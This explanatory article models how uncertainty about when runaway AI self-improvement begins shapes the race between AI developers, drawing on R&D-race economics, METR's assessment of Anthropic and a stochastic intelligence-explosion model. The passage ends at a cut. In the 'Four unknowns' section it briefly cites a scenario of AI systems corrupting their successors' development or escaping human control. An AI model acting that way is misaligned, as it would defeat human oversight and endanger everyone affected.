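# How uncertainty about the nearness of runaway AI self-improvement affects the race to reach it

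## The race to self-improving AI and what its competitors do not know

In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one again. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now have AI write most of their code, and they compete to automate the rest of the research.

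None of the competitors can tell how close runaway self-improvement is. This uncertainty might change how much they spend on speed, how much caution they give up for it, and how long they stay in the race, which together make up what economists would call their racing intensity. Models of research races differ even on whether the uncertainty raises or lowers that intensity.

### The loop and its threshold

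Twenty-two researchers, some of them employed by rival developers, describe the mechanism in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds still better systems. Leading developers employ thousands of human researchers. Once AI can do this work at expert level, a single developer's computers could run the equivalent of millions of researchers, if running costs are similar to today's.

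Several frictions slow the loop. Easy ideas run out, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks are hard to automate, and a long training run can take three months or more however clever its designers are. The self-improvement threshold is the level of capability at which the loop overcomes these frictions and starts to accelerate without a matching increase in human effort. Below the threshold, AI speeds up research, but each gain leads to a smaller one.

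For the case where AI does all the research, economists use a single number, the returns to research effort, to summarise whether AI labour grows fast enough to outrun the rising difficulty of new ideas. Progress accelerates if the number is above one and fades if it is below one. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, based on limited historical data. They conclude that AI's contribution to research has not yet reached the threshold but is probably approaching it.

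Being first could matter far more here than in most industries, because accelerating progress widens a lead. If the returns stayed at the estimated levels and no other bottleneck appeared, the same authors calculate, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A rival three months behind would then lack progress that takes thirty months at today's pace. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives this widening gap as a reason to expect a winner-take-all race. The lead could shrink, though, as employees change jobs and rivals copy what they see. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that if improvements spread easily enough between developers, the industry as a whole can enter self-amplifying growth even though no single developer has. The advantage of being first would then be much smaller.

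### The simplest race

Economists have modelled research contests mathematically since the 1970s. In the plainest version two developers each choose an amount of effort, x₁ and x₂, which they pay for in full at the start. Success then arrives at random. The first to succeed takes the whole prize and the other gets nothing. Developer 1 expects to gain

λx₁V / (r + λ(x₁ + x₂)) − x₁

Here V is the value of winning, and λ (lambda) is the discovery rate, the chance per unit of time and effort that a developer makes the breakthrough, given that it has not yet happened. A developer with effort x₁ succeeds at rate λx₁. The discount rate r measures impatience. At r = 0.1, a prize a year away is worth roughly a tenth less than the same prize today. The final x₁ is the cost of the developer's effort.

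The formula comes from adding up developer 1's chances of winning at each possible moment, weighted by what the prize would be worth then. The probability that neither developer has succeeded by time t is e^(−λ(x₁+x₂)t), and developer 1's chance of succeeding in the next instant is then λx₁ times the length of that instant. Multiplying these two probabilities by the discounted prize, Ve^(−rt), and summing over all t gives the formula. It is the product of three factors: developer 1's share of total effort, x₁/(x₁ + x₂), which is its probability of winning; the prize V; and λ(x₁ + x₂)/(r + λ(x₁ + x₂)), which is the fraction of the prize's value left, on average, after the wait.

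To illustrate the effect of competition in the model, let V = 100, λ = 0.02 and r = 0.1 a year. A developer with no rival does best by spending 17.4, waits 2.9 years on average and expects a net gain of 60.3. With two developers, each spending what is best given the other's choice, both spend 24.8 and expect to gain 20.6, and the breakthrough comes after about one year on average. Rivalry therefore brings the breakthrough forward by nearly two years and reduces the total expected net gain by almost a third, to 41.3.

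A developer's best spending rises from 17.4 to 25 as its rival's spending rises from zero to 20. If the rival spends more than that, the developer's best spending falls, because more of the money would go to a race it is already likely to lose. Even in this simple setting, fear of a rival can therefore raise or lower effort.

The model is a useful starting point because its developers know things that real developers do not know for certain. They know λ and V, and each can work out what the other will spend. They also know that neither can be ahead, because past work does not accumulate. After ten years without success, a developer is exactly as likely to succeed in the next month as it was in the first.

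### Reading the distance

AI researchers disagree about what progress toward runaway self-improvement would look like. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from leading developers, universities and elsewhere. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path of incremental improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome.

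Their milestones were just as varied. The interviewees cited coding ability eight times, single demonstrations such as a newly discovered algorithm five times, and a measured boost in researchers' productivity three times. One company scientist believed in a "bootstrapping level", at which a model can judge its own answers well enough that human time is no longer the constraint. Another participant expected only gradual change. A forecasting researcher pointed out that the more concrete any proposed marker is, the more loosely it is connected to the explosion it is meant to signal. The interviewees were not a random sample (182 people received invitations), and their views are now more than a year old, but the disagreement was among experts with the best view of the work.

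Several interviewees named the time horizon as a milestone. This measure, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In 2025 one interviewee thought it was possible to estimate when models would reach a 40-hour horizon. METR's original chart had the horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, the five doublings the interviewee guessed were still needed would take twenty months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks. They found that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to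 measure.

No one can derive a date for the threshold from time horizons, because no one knows how many hours of horizon it takes. Horizons also measure some abilities much better than others. METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful; models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reported. Fifteen of Field's interviewees had this sort of judgment in mind when they distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and many expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

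Even the horizon has been hard to predict. *i underestimated ai capabilities again* reports a forecast from early 2026 that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a range from 15 to 40. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours. Within weeks a new model reached roughly twelve, and the forecaster decided that the guess had been too low.

Developers can also study their own operations. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, alongside its chief executive's call for a coordinated slowdown. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February (March, according to Chan and colleagues). According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology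 outlet IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, and had Claude investigate and grade each on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. More than 90% of the work was at least collaborative, and none was fully autonomous.

The rise from 1% to 26% in half a year is weak evidence that runaway self-improvement is near. A share of tasks is a poor measure of how strong the self-improvement loop is, because the remaining tasks may be the ones that limit overall progress, and the system under study did the grading.

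The closest outside look came from a small METR team that spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the team estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. AP (2026) said more simply that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. But the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain how to combine it. In a companion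 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Although Anthropic had defined that threshold in advance, people with access to internal data still could not say for certain whether the models had crossed it.

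Readers drew different lessons. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement possibly less than a year away. Davidson (2026) argued in *Updates from METR report* that the findings were strong evidence that AI would soon do all of AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit progress later.

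A speed-up is also weak evidence of runaway self-improvement because, in Burtsev's model, the threshold depends on the ratio of how much an improvement raises later research productivity to how quickly further progress gets harder. When this ratio is above one, gains grow from one development cycle to the next. Hiring more people or buying more computers speeds up progress without changing the ratio, so a developer can move very fast and still be below the threshold. A developer can also cross the threshold without seeing anything unusual. Suppose the ratio is 1.1, improvements take six months to feed back into research, and rising difficulty alone would cut productivity by about 63% a year. By Burtsev's formula, a small extra gain would then take more than ten years to double. The model also implies that developers can reach the threshold at different levels of AI capability, since the ratio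 depends on how well an organisation tests and uses what its AI produces.

### An explosion without a date

The uncertainty described so far comes from poor measurement, which better data might fix. A mathematical result from October 2026 suggests that some uncertainty would remain even then. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes the standard equation for an intelligence explosion, in which capability becomes infinite on a definite date, and replaces its smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random.

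In their model, each improvement multiplies capability by the same factor, and higher capability makes the next improvement come sooner on average. If each improvement doubles capability, then with the returns that Chan and colleagues use as central values, each wait is on average 76% as long as the one before. If the first wait averages 4.5 months, the next two average 3.4 and 2.6, and infinitely many improvements take an average of 19 months in total. The actual waits are random, and the middle 90% of totals runs from 9.7 to 31.9 months.

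After eight doublings, the average wait has shrunk to about half a month and the mean time remaining to 2.2 months. The forecast is now more certain in calendar terms, with a 90% range of about 1.1 to 3.7 months, but the top of the range is still 3.3 times the bottom, exactly as at the start. The ratio stays the same because, after any number of improvements, the rest of the process is a copy of the whole with every wait shortened by the same factor. The distribution of the remaining time therefore changes in scale but not in shape, and relative uncertainty never falls, even for a forecaster who knows every parameter.

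Its width depends on whether progress comes in small or large steps. The table gives Li and colleagues' figures in months. The last column is for an idealised observer who sees every improvement as it arrives, knows the starting rate, and wants to tell acceleration from steady progress with at most a 5% chance of error.

| Effect of one improvement on capability | Mean time to explosion | Middle 90% of outcomes | Chance within a year | Mean time left when the observer can tell |
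|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% gain | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | almost none | 10.1 |
| 10% gain | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 14% | 1.7 |
| Tenfold gain | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 20% | 0.3 |

If progress comes in doublings, the observer needs nine of them, which take 17.3 months on average, and by then the explosion is less than two months away. For a year-long response to have a 95% chance of being ready in time, it has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. The example begins with an expected doubling time of 4.5 months, which would already be too late to start such a response.

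These figures are meant as illustrations, not as forecasts. In the model, there is only one developer, and AI does all the research with no shortage of computing power or data. Improvements are independent and never negative, the strength of the feedback never changes, and each wait is memoryless, like the success times in the simple race. Any fixed delay between making an improvement and using it removes the infinite endpoint, although growth remains extraordinarily fast. The process in the example is past the self-improvement threshold from the first day, so the explosion time in the theorem is how long the acceleration takes to play out after that, not when the threshold is crossed.

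A developer that does not know the strength of the feedback is in a worse position. Using a plausible spread of values for the returns, Li and colleagues find a 74% chance of an explosion under full automation. If one happens, the median wait in the smooth version of the model is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. The tail is so long that the average wait is infinite. Evidence can reduce the uncertainty about the strength of the feedback, but not the randomness of the waits themselves.

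### Four unknowns

A developer can be uncertain about several things, and each affects the race differently. One is how hard the breakthrough is, which the payoff formula represents as the discovery rate λ. The academics and company scientists in Field's interviews disagreed mostly about this. A developer unsure of λ learns from its own failures, because every year without success makes a low λ more likely.

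A developer might know quite precisely how fast its models improve and still not know the capability level at which runaway self-improvement begins, which could be a 40-hour time horizon or a 4,000-hour one. Each level that models pass without takeoff rules out one possible threshold, so the remaining possibilities are all higher.

Developers also do not know where their rivals stand, partly because rivals deliberately withhold information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's assessors had found most informative from their assessment, saying it could speed up other developers. In the simple race only the rival's effort matters, but when progress accumulates, a developer must also guess how far its rival has come.

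Finally, nobody knows whether crossing the threshold is dangerous. Chan and colleagues describe AI systems that corrupt the development of their successors or escape human control, with consequences as severe as human extinction, but also medical cures that arrive years early. In the formula, V might be an enormous gain for the winner or a loss for everybody.

### Near is different from unsure

Much of the public argument is about whether the threshold is near, which is a separate question from how uncertainty about its timing affects the race. Suppose one developer is sure the breakthrough will take three years, a second is sure it will take one, and a third gives even odds to one year and five. The second may well race harder than the first simply because it expects the breakthrough sooner. The third expects three years on average, like the first, but is unsure. Comparing the first with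 the third isolates the effect of spread, meaning more uncertainty around the same average.

Even that comparison depends on whether one averages waits or success rates. Expected waits of one and five years average three years. The corresponding success rates are 1 and 0.2 a year, which average 0.6, and a steady rate of 0.6 a year means an expected wait of about 1.7 years. Greater uncertainty about the wait therefore changes the expected rate even if the expected wait stays the same.

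News often changes both how near runaway self-improvement seems and how uncertain its nearness is. METR's report on Anthropic led Davidson to expect full automation sooner but left it unclear how strong the self-improvement loop would be. If developers spend more after such a report, the increase alone does not show whether they are responding to nearness or to uncertainty.

On one view, uncertainty makes the race more intense. A developer that does not know where the threshold lies cannot rule out that it is close, or that a rival will reach it next month. If the winner takes nearly everything, the developer would lose far more by easing off at the wrong moment than by working needlessly hard for a few months, so it acts on the chance that the threshold is close even when it thinks a later date more likely. Its rivals reason the same way. Each then moves earlier than it would alone, which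 economists call preemption, and because none can see how far the others have got, none can safely assume it has time for caution.

On the opposing view, uncertainty slows the race. A developer that does not know whether the breakthrough is feasible grows more pessimistic with each year of failure, until the chance of success no longer justifies the cost. Uncertainty also makes waiting more valuable. A developer cannot recover the money it spends on a giant training run if the approach fails, but if it waits a year, it can see what others achieve and better judge the odds before spending.

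## How the shape of the uncertainty changes the incentive to invest

Preemption and pessimism both depend on what developers see during the race, but uncertainty can change their effort even if they see nothing. Suppose two developers choose their effort once, at the start, and learn nothing more until one of them succeeds. If neither is sure how hard the breakthrough is, each has to choose an effort that makes sense on average across the possibilities. That effort can be lower or higher than the one it would choose if it knew the difficulty.

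The simple race, with its one-off payment, goes back to Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979). There, the discovery rate may rise faster than spending at first and more slowly later, whereas in the simple race it rises in proportion to spending. Loury found that each firm invests less when it has more rivals, but the first discovery comes sooner. In the simple race with the values used earlier (V = 100, λ = 0.02, r = 0.1), adding a third developer lowers each developer's spending from 24.8 to 21.4 and raises total spending from 49.6 to 64.1.

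In Loury's model, firms know their discovery rate. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) credits the economist Choi with the first model of a race in which firms do not know it. Firms in Choi's model also learn about the rate from each other's successes. Leaving out this learning isolates the effect of the uncertainty.

### An unknown discovery rate

A developer should keep adding to its effort until the last unit of spending raises its expected winnings by exactly one unit. For developer 1 in the simple race, this means

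Vλ(r + λx₂) / (r + λ(x₁ + x₂))² = 1

The developers are identical, so both end up at the same effort x, and the condition becomes

Vλ(r + λx) / (r + 2λx)² = 1

Multiplying both sides by x and rearranging gives a version that is easier to read:

x = (V/4) × [1 − (r / (r + 2λx))²]

The ratio r/(r + 2λx) is the average fraction of the prize's value lost to waiting. Without this loss, each developer would spend a quarter of the prize, or 25 when V = 100. Slower discovery increases the loss and reduces how much each developer spends.

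Suppose r = 0.1 and both developers know that λ is 0.01. Each then spends 24.3, the breakthrough takes 2.1 years on average, and the wait reduces the prize's value by 17%. Now suppose they think λ is equally likely to be 0.002 or 0.018, which still averages 0.01. Calculating their effort now requires averaging the square of this loss over the two possible rates, and each developer's spending drops to 21.2.

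Effort falls because extra speed has diminishing returns. If both developers kept spending 24.3, the high rate would reduce the loss from waiting only from 17% to 10%, while the low rate would raise it to 51%. On average, the loss would rise. Returns diminish at every value of λ, so in this model any uncertainty that leaves the average rate unchanged lowers effort.

How much it lowers effort depends on the developers' patience:

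| Discount rate r | Effort if λ is surely 0.01 | Effort if λ is 0.002 or 0.018 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20.5 | 14.6 |
| 0.1 | 24.3 | 21.2 |
| 0.01 | 25.0 | 24.9 |

At a discount rate of 1%, the spread of possible difficulties hardly affects investment. *Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2018) derives the limiting case, in which firms are very patient and the discovery rate is proportional to investment. Loury's race then becomes a contest in which a firm's chance of winning is its share of total investment, and the discovery rate no longer matters. Two patient developers each spend a quarter of the prize whether the breakthrough is easy or hard, so uncertainty about its difficulty cannot change how much they spend.

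AI developers may be much less patient than the interest rate suggests. A developer that fears its investors will leave, or that the prize will vanish for some other reason, has reason to discount the future more steeply. The top row of the table describes such a developer better than the bottom row. None of these figures is an estimate for AI, since nobody knows λ, V or r, but they show how the model responds to different values.

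### The same ignorance measured in years

AI forecasters usually think about how long the breakthrough will take. In the model, that corresponds to 1/λ, the average wait if total effort were one unit. Spreading out 1/λ can have the opposite effect from spreading out λ.

Suppose both developers are sure that 1/λ is 833, which makes the breakthrough very distant. Each developer's effort is then only 5.4, and they wait 77 years on average. If they instead think 1/λ is equally likely to be 333 or 1,333, the average is still 833, but each developer's effort more than doubles to 11.6. The expected wait is then 14 years if 1/λ is 333 and 58 years if it is 1,333.

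This happens because the developers discount the prize at 10% a year. A prize 77 years away is already worth so little that moving it further off lowers its value only a little, while moving it closer raises it a lot. With effort at 5.4, the developers can expect to keep 12% of the prize's value if 1/λ is known to be 833. That share would rise by 13 points to 25% if 1/λ were 333, but fall by only 4 points to 8% if it were 1,333. The chance that the finish is closer than expected therefore adds more to the prize's expected value than the chance that it is further away takes off.

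A little uncertainty about 1/λ raises effort only if the expected wait for the first success is longer than 1/(2r), which is five years at a discount rate of 10%. If the expected wait is shorter, the uncertainty lowers effort. For instance, if 1/λ is known to be 100, the expected wait is only about two years, and replacing that value with an even chance of 20 or 180 lowers the developers' effort slightly, from 24.3 to 24.1.

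So whether uncertainty raises effort depends on the kind of certainty it replaces. The table compares each of the two uncertain beliefs with three alternatives. In the last column, both developers learn the true λ before they choose how much to spend, and the figure is the average of what they would spend in the two cases.

| Belief about λ | Effort when unsure | Sure of the average λ | Sure of the average 1/λ | After learning the true λ |
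|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 or 0.018 | 21.2 | 24.3 | 21.0 | 20.1 |
| 0.00075 or 0.003 | 11.6 | 14.5 | 5.4 | 9.9 |

The second row is the belief about distant waits from the example above (1/λ is 1,333 when λ is 0.00075). Uncertainty lowers effort from 14.5 to 11.6 if the average rate is held fixed, and raises it from 5.4 to 11.6 if the average wait is held fixed. The developers, their beliefs and their spending are the same in both comparisons.

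The last column is perhaps the most useful for policy, because it shows what would happen if someone published a perfect forecast. Average spending would fall in both examples. In the second, developers who learned that λ was 0.00075 would not compete, since even the first unit of spending would bring in less than it cost. Developers who learned that it was 0.003 would spend 19.8. But a perfect forecast would make the race fiercer when the breakthrough was easy, which may be when caution matters most.

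Loury's conclusion about competition also depends on his assumption that developers pay once. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) reformulates his model so that developers keep paying until one of them succeeds. Each developer then spends more when it has more rivals, the reverse of Loury's result. Because everyone stops paying when one developer succeeds, an expensive programme costs less in total when rivals are likely to finish soon.

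Continuing costs also make a spread in λ more discouraging, at least in a simple example. Suppose a developer that spends x a year discovers at rate λ√x, so doubling its spending less than doubles its speed, and that it must keep its yearly spending fixed until someone wins. With V = 100 and r = 0.1, a sure λ of 0.1 leads each developer to spend 12.9 a year. An even chance of 0.02 or 0.18 cuts this to 3.3, because if the breakthrough turns out to be hard, the developer both waits longer for the prize and pays for longer. AI developers face both kinds of cost. They spend a great deal on a data centre before they can use it for research, then keep paying for salaries and electricity.

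### An unknown finish line

A developer working toward the self-improvement threshold builds on its past work and rules out possible thresholds as it goes, unlike a developer in the simple race. The economists Kamien and Schwartz analysed a project like this in *Risky R & D with Rivalry* (1974), where a firm knows neither how much effort its project requires nor what its rivals will do.

Let c be the capability level a developer has reached, and let F(c) be the probability, as the developer saw it at the start, that the threshold lies at or below c. The density f(c) describes how much of that probability lies around c, so the initial probability that the threshold lies within a small step of size Δ just above c is about f(c)Δ. But the developer is already at c and has seen no takeoff. It can rule out all the lower levels, which leaves it with total probability 1 − F(c), and it must scale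 up what remains so that the probabilities add to one again. The chance that the next small step crosses the threshold is therefore f(c)Δ/(1 − F(c)), or

f(c) / (1 − F(c))

per unit of capability. This is the counterpart of the discovery rate, with progress in place of time and effort. Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang (2024), in *Tournaments with a Standard*, sort probability distributions by whether this ratio rises or falls. It rises for a uniform distribution, which treats all levels within a range as equally likely, and for the bell-shaped normal distribution. It is constant for an exponential distribution and falls for a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very high values.

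Three priors that each put the threshold at level 5 on average show how much the shape matters. The uniform prior runs from 0 to 10 and gives a chance per unit of 1/(10 − c). The exponential prior gives 0.2 at every level. The Pareto prior, shifted to start at zero, gives 2/(5 + c). A fourth prior keeps the uniform range but adds a 30% chance that there is no threshold.

The last three columns of the table show the value of continuing from each level for a developer with no rival. The developer wins 100 at the threshold, pays 10 for each unit of capability, does not discount the future and can stop at any time.

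| Prior | Chance at 0 | Chance at 5 | Chance at 9 | Value at 0 | Value at 5 | Value at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 50 | 75 | 95 |
| Exponential | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Pareto | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 56 | 25 | 9 |
| Uniform, 30% no threshold | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 5 | 17 | 10 |

At level 5, the first three developers have the same chance of succeeding on the next small step, but continuing is worth three times as much to the first as to the third. The first knows it has at most five units left, while the third now expects another ten, twice what it expected at the start.

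*Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1986) studies a single firm that does not know how much progress its project needs, and finds that its best rate of spending generally rises and falls with the project's expected value. These values therefore imply that a developer with the uniform prior would speed up as it advanced, one with the exponential prior would hold steady, and one with the Pareto prior would slow down. An earlier version of the article also shows that a firm always prefers the riskier of two projects with the same expected difficulty. The Pareto row gives a small example. Its starting value is 56, compared with 50 for a threshold known to lie at exactly level 5, because the developer can give up at level 15 and avoid paying for the worst cases. Discounting strengthens the preference for risk, for the same reason that a spread in waiting times raised effort in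 the distant race.

The shape of the uncertainty matters more when a developer has a rival. If both developers face the same threshold, whoever is ahead reaches it first, and the chance of crossing it per unit of progress measures how dangerous it is to be behind at a given moment. Under the uniform prior, when a developer trails slightly at level 0, the leader's next full unit of progress has a 10% chance of settling the race, and by level 9 it is certain to. Under the Pareto prior, the danger is greatest at the beginning, so rivals have the most reason to hurry then.

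### What each prior would mean for AI

A uniform prior makes sense for a developer that believes there is an upper limit on where the threshold could lie. If it measures capability by the share of AI research that AI itself carries out, it can argue that the threshold, if one exists, is between zero and 100%. When Anthropic's estimate of Claude's share went from 1% to 26%, someone who had thought every percentage point equally likely would have raised the chance of crossing the threshold at the next point from 1.0% to 1.4%. That increase is modest, but the chance would rise faster at higher shares, reaching 10% at a share of 90%.

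Bell-shaped forecasts lead to similar conclusions. A forecaster who expects takeoff at a certain level of AI capability, give or take some margin, becomes steadily more convinced that it is imminent as AI reaches and passes that level. If many developers think this way, the lack of a takeoff so far will not reassure them.

The exponential prior fits the view of the academics in Field's interviews who thought that automating AI research would require new ideas. A missing idea could turn up at any level, and progress on existing benchmarks would be weak evidence of how close it was. *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) uses this prior for a race in which firms build up knowledge. It calls the prior extremely "diffuse" because, if success has not yet come, each addition to knowledge is as likely as any other to bring it. Firms in the model therefore choose their speed based on the date,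 regardless of how much they have learned. They still accelerate, because a final date is approaching and later costs are discounted.

The word "diffuse" overstates the uncertainty in an exponential prior. A developer with this prior has a definite view of the average distance left to the threshold, and keeps that view however far it goes. If it expected 5 units at the start and has since covered 50 without takeoff, it still expects 5 more. A developer that really did not know the scale of the problem would by then suspect that its original estimate was far too low.

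A Pareto prior suits a developer that does not know even the order of magnitude of the threshold. The longer the developer goes without success, the further away it thinks the threshold is. Li and colleagues' model produces the same pattern in calendar time after AI takes over all research. If nobody knows how strong the feedback is, a long wait suggests that it is weak, since strong feedback would already have led to an explosion. Under their illustrative prior, and supposing that an explosion will happen eventually, the probability of waiting longer than t months approaches 8.67/t for long waits. If none has happened after t months, the chance of an explosion in the next month is then roughly 1/t, which is 1.7% after five years and 0.8% after ten.

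Whether the chance per step rises or falls also depends on how one measures a step. A developer might think the threshold lies somewhere between a time horizon of 40 hours and one of 4,000, with every doubling in between equally likely to contain it. At 40 hours, the next doubling has a 15% chance of crossing the threshold. If the developer reaches 400 hours without crossing it, the next doubling has a 30% chance. But the chance per extra hour of horizon falls from 0.54% at 40 hours to 0.11% at 400.

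For investment decisions, progress is best measured in steps of equal cost. If each doubling costs the same, the developer's incentive to continue grows as it advances. If each doubling costs twice as much as the one before, a doubling from 400 hours costs ten times as much as one from 40, and a given sum buys only a fifth of the chance of reaching the threshold that it bought earlier. Two developers who agree completely about where the threshold might be can still disagree about whether to spend more if one expects costs to climb faster.

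The pace of progress also matters, because the chance of crossing in a given year is the chance per unit of capability multiplied by the number of units gained that year. If progress accelerates from one unit a year at level 0 to two units a year at level 5, the yearly rate of crossing rises from 0.1 to 0.4 under the uniform prior and from 0.2 to 0.4 under the exponential prior. Under the Pareto prior it stays at 0.4, because the faster progress exactly offsets the lower chance per unit. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before could therefore mean that the yearly rate of crossing had quadrupled or that it had not changed, depending on the prior.

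The same calculation applies if the unknown level triggers a disaster instead of a takeoff, but rivals must then decide how far to go before stopping. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) examines that decision.

### When there may be no threshold

All of this changes if the threshold might not exist. In Li and colleagues' illustration, there is about a one-in-four chance of no explosion. They also take up Chan and colleagues' point that physical limits must eventually push the returns to research below one. A developer that has not crossed the threshold before those limits start to bind may never cross it.

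In the fourth row of the table above, the developer gives a 30% chance that no threshold exists and spreads the other 70% evenly over levels 0 to 10. Its chance per unit is 0.07/(1 − 0.07c), which starts at 0.07, reaches 0.19 at level 9, and climbs a little further before dropping to zero at level 10, beyond which no threshold is possible. As the developer advances without finding a threshold, the probability that none exists rises from 30% at the start to 46% at level 5 and 81% at level 9.

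The next step can become more likely to succeed while the whole project becomes less likely to. Each level the developer passes without finding a threshold makes it less likely that one exists, but also leaves fewer levels where it could be. Within the range, the second effect matters more for the next step. The value of continuing depends on both effects. It rises from 5 to about 18 near level 6, then falls to 10 at level 9 because few steps are left, even though the chance per step is still increasing.

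Such a developer would keep spending on the last few steps even though it thought there was an 80% chance that no threshold existed, because the prize is large enough and the remaining distance short enough to justify the cost. Observers could easily mistake this spending for confidence that runaway self-improvement was close. Once the developer passed level 10, it would have no reason to spend more on the search, so it would stop abruptly rather than gradually.

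## Growing pessimistic when the breakthrough does not come

In the one-off contest, developers could not respond to failure because they had already spent their money. Developers that spend gradually can stop once failure has made them pessimistic enough, and the economic case that uncertainty slows a race depends largely on this ability to stop.

### When to give up

*Startups and Upstarts* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) uses a simple version of the race in Choi's *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (1991). The breakthrough is feasible with probability p. If it is feasible, each active developer succeeds at rate λ a year; otherwise, none can succeed. The first to succeed wins V. Each developer works at a fixed pace, pays c a year while it competes, and cannot return after quitting.

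If the breakthrough is feasible, the probability that both developers are still without success after t years is e^(−2λt). If it is infeasible, that probability is 1. By Bayes' rule, t years of failure multiply the odds of feasibility by the ratio of the two:

p_t / (1 − p_t) = e^(−2λt) × p / (1 − p)

Here p_t is the developers' belief after t years. With only one developer active, the factor is e^(−λt), because there is then one failure each year instead of two.

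Continuing costs c a year and brings in an expected p_tλV a year from the prize. A developer whose only stake is the prize therefore stops when p_tλV falls to c, so its exit belief is c/(λV). The chance that the rival wins does not appear in this condition. Moscarini and Squintani (2007) explain in *Competitive Experimentation with Private Information* that if the rival wins in the next instant, the developer gets nothing whether or not it has quit. Interim revenue or a runner-up's loss would change the condition.

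Suppose λ is 0.2, V is 1,000, c is 20, and two developers start with p at 0.5. The exit belief is 20/200, or 10%. Without a breakthrough, their belief falls to 31% after two years and 17% after four, and reaches 10% after about 5.5 years, when both quit. A single developer would take 11 years to reach the same point. In either case, a feasible breakthrough has an eight-in-nine chance of arriving before the research stops, so competition here halves the search time without changing the chance of success.

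At the start, the developers consider discovery rates of 0.2 and zero equally likely, so the average is 0.1. If they were instead sure that the rate was 0.1, each would expect to gain 100 a year at a cost of 20, and no amount of failure would change that. They would race until one of them won. Because they are uncertain, the race lasts at most 5.5 years, even though the average rate at the start is the same.

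A larger prize delays the exit, but less than proportionally. When the prize V is 10,000, the exit belief is 1% and the developers stay in the race for 11.5 years. Each further tenfold increase in V adds a little under six years.

### More uncertainty, faster discouragement

An all-or-nothing belief about feasibility is an extreme case. Moscarini and Squintani let the discovery rate λ take any positive value, with a gamma distribution whose average and spread can vary separately. The table uses that distribution for two developers with the same prize and running cost as before. The average discovery rate is 0.1 in every row.

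| Standard deviation of λ | Years until both quit | Chance that one succeeds first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80 | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 33% |

As long as nobody succeeds, the expected value of the discovery rate λ falls each year at a speed equal to the number of active developers times the variance of λ. The more uncertain developers are about the rate, the more they learn from a year without a breakthrough. Doubling the standard deviation of λ quadruples the variance, so the expected rate falls to a given level in a quarter of the time.

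The shape of the belief matters as well as its spread. The all-or-nothing belief also has a standard deviation of 0.1, but developers who hold it exit after 5.5 years instead of 20. They take failure as a sign that the breakthrough is impossible, whereas developers whose belief follows the gamma distribution take it as a sign that the breakthrough is slow, and so may still be worth pursuing.

Moscarini and Squintani write that greater variance keeps firms in the race longer because they have more to gain from finding out. With the average held fixed, their formula supports this only if the average rate is too low to cover the running cost, so that a firm enters only if it has encouraging private evidence. If the average rate alone justifies entry, more variance shortens the race.

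### Effort that fades

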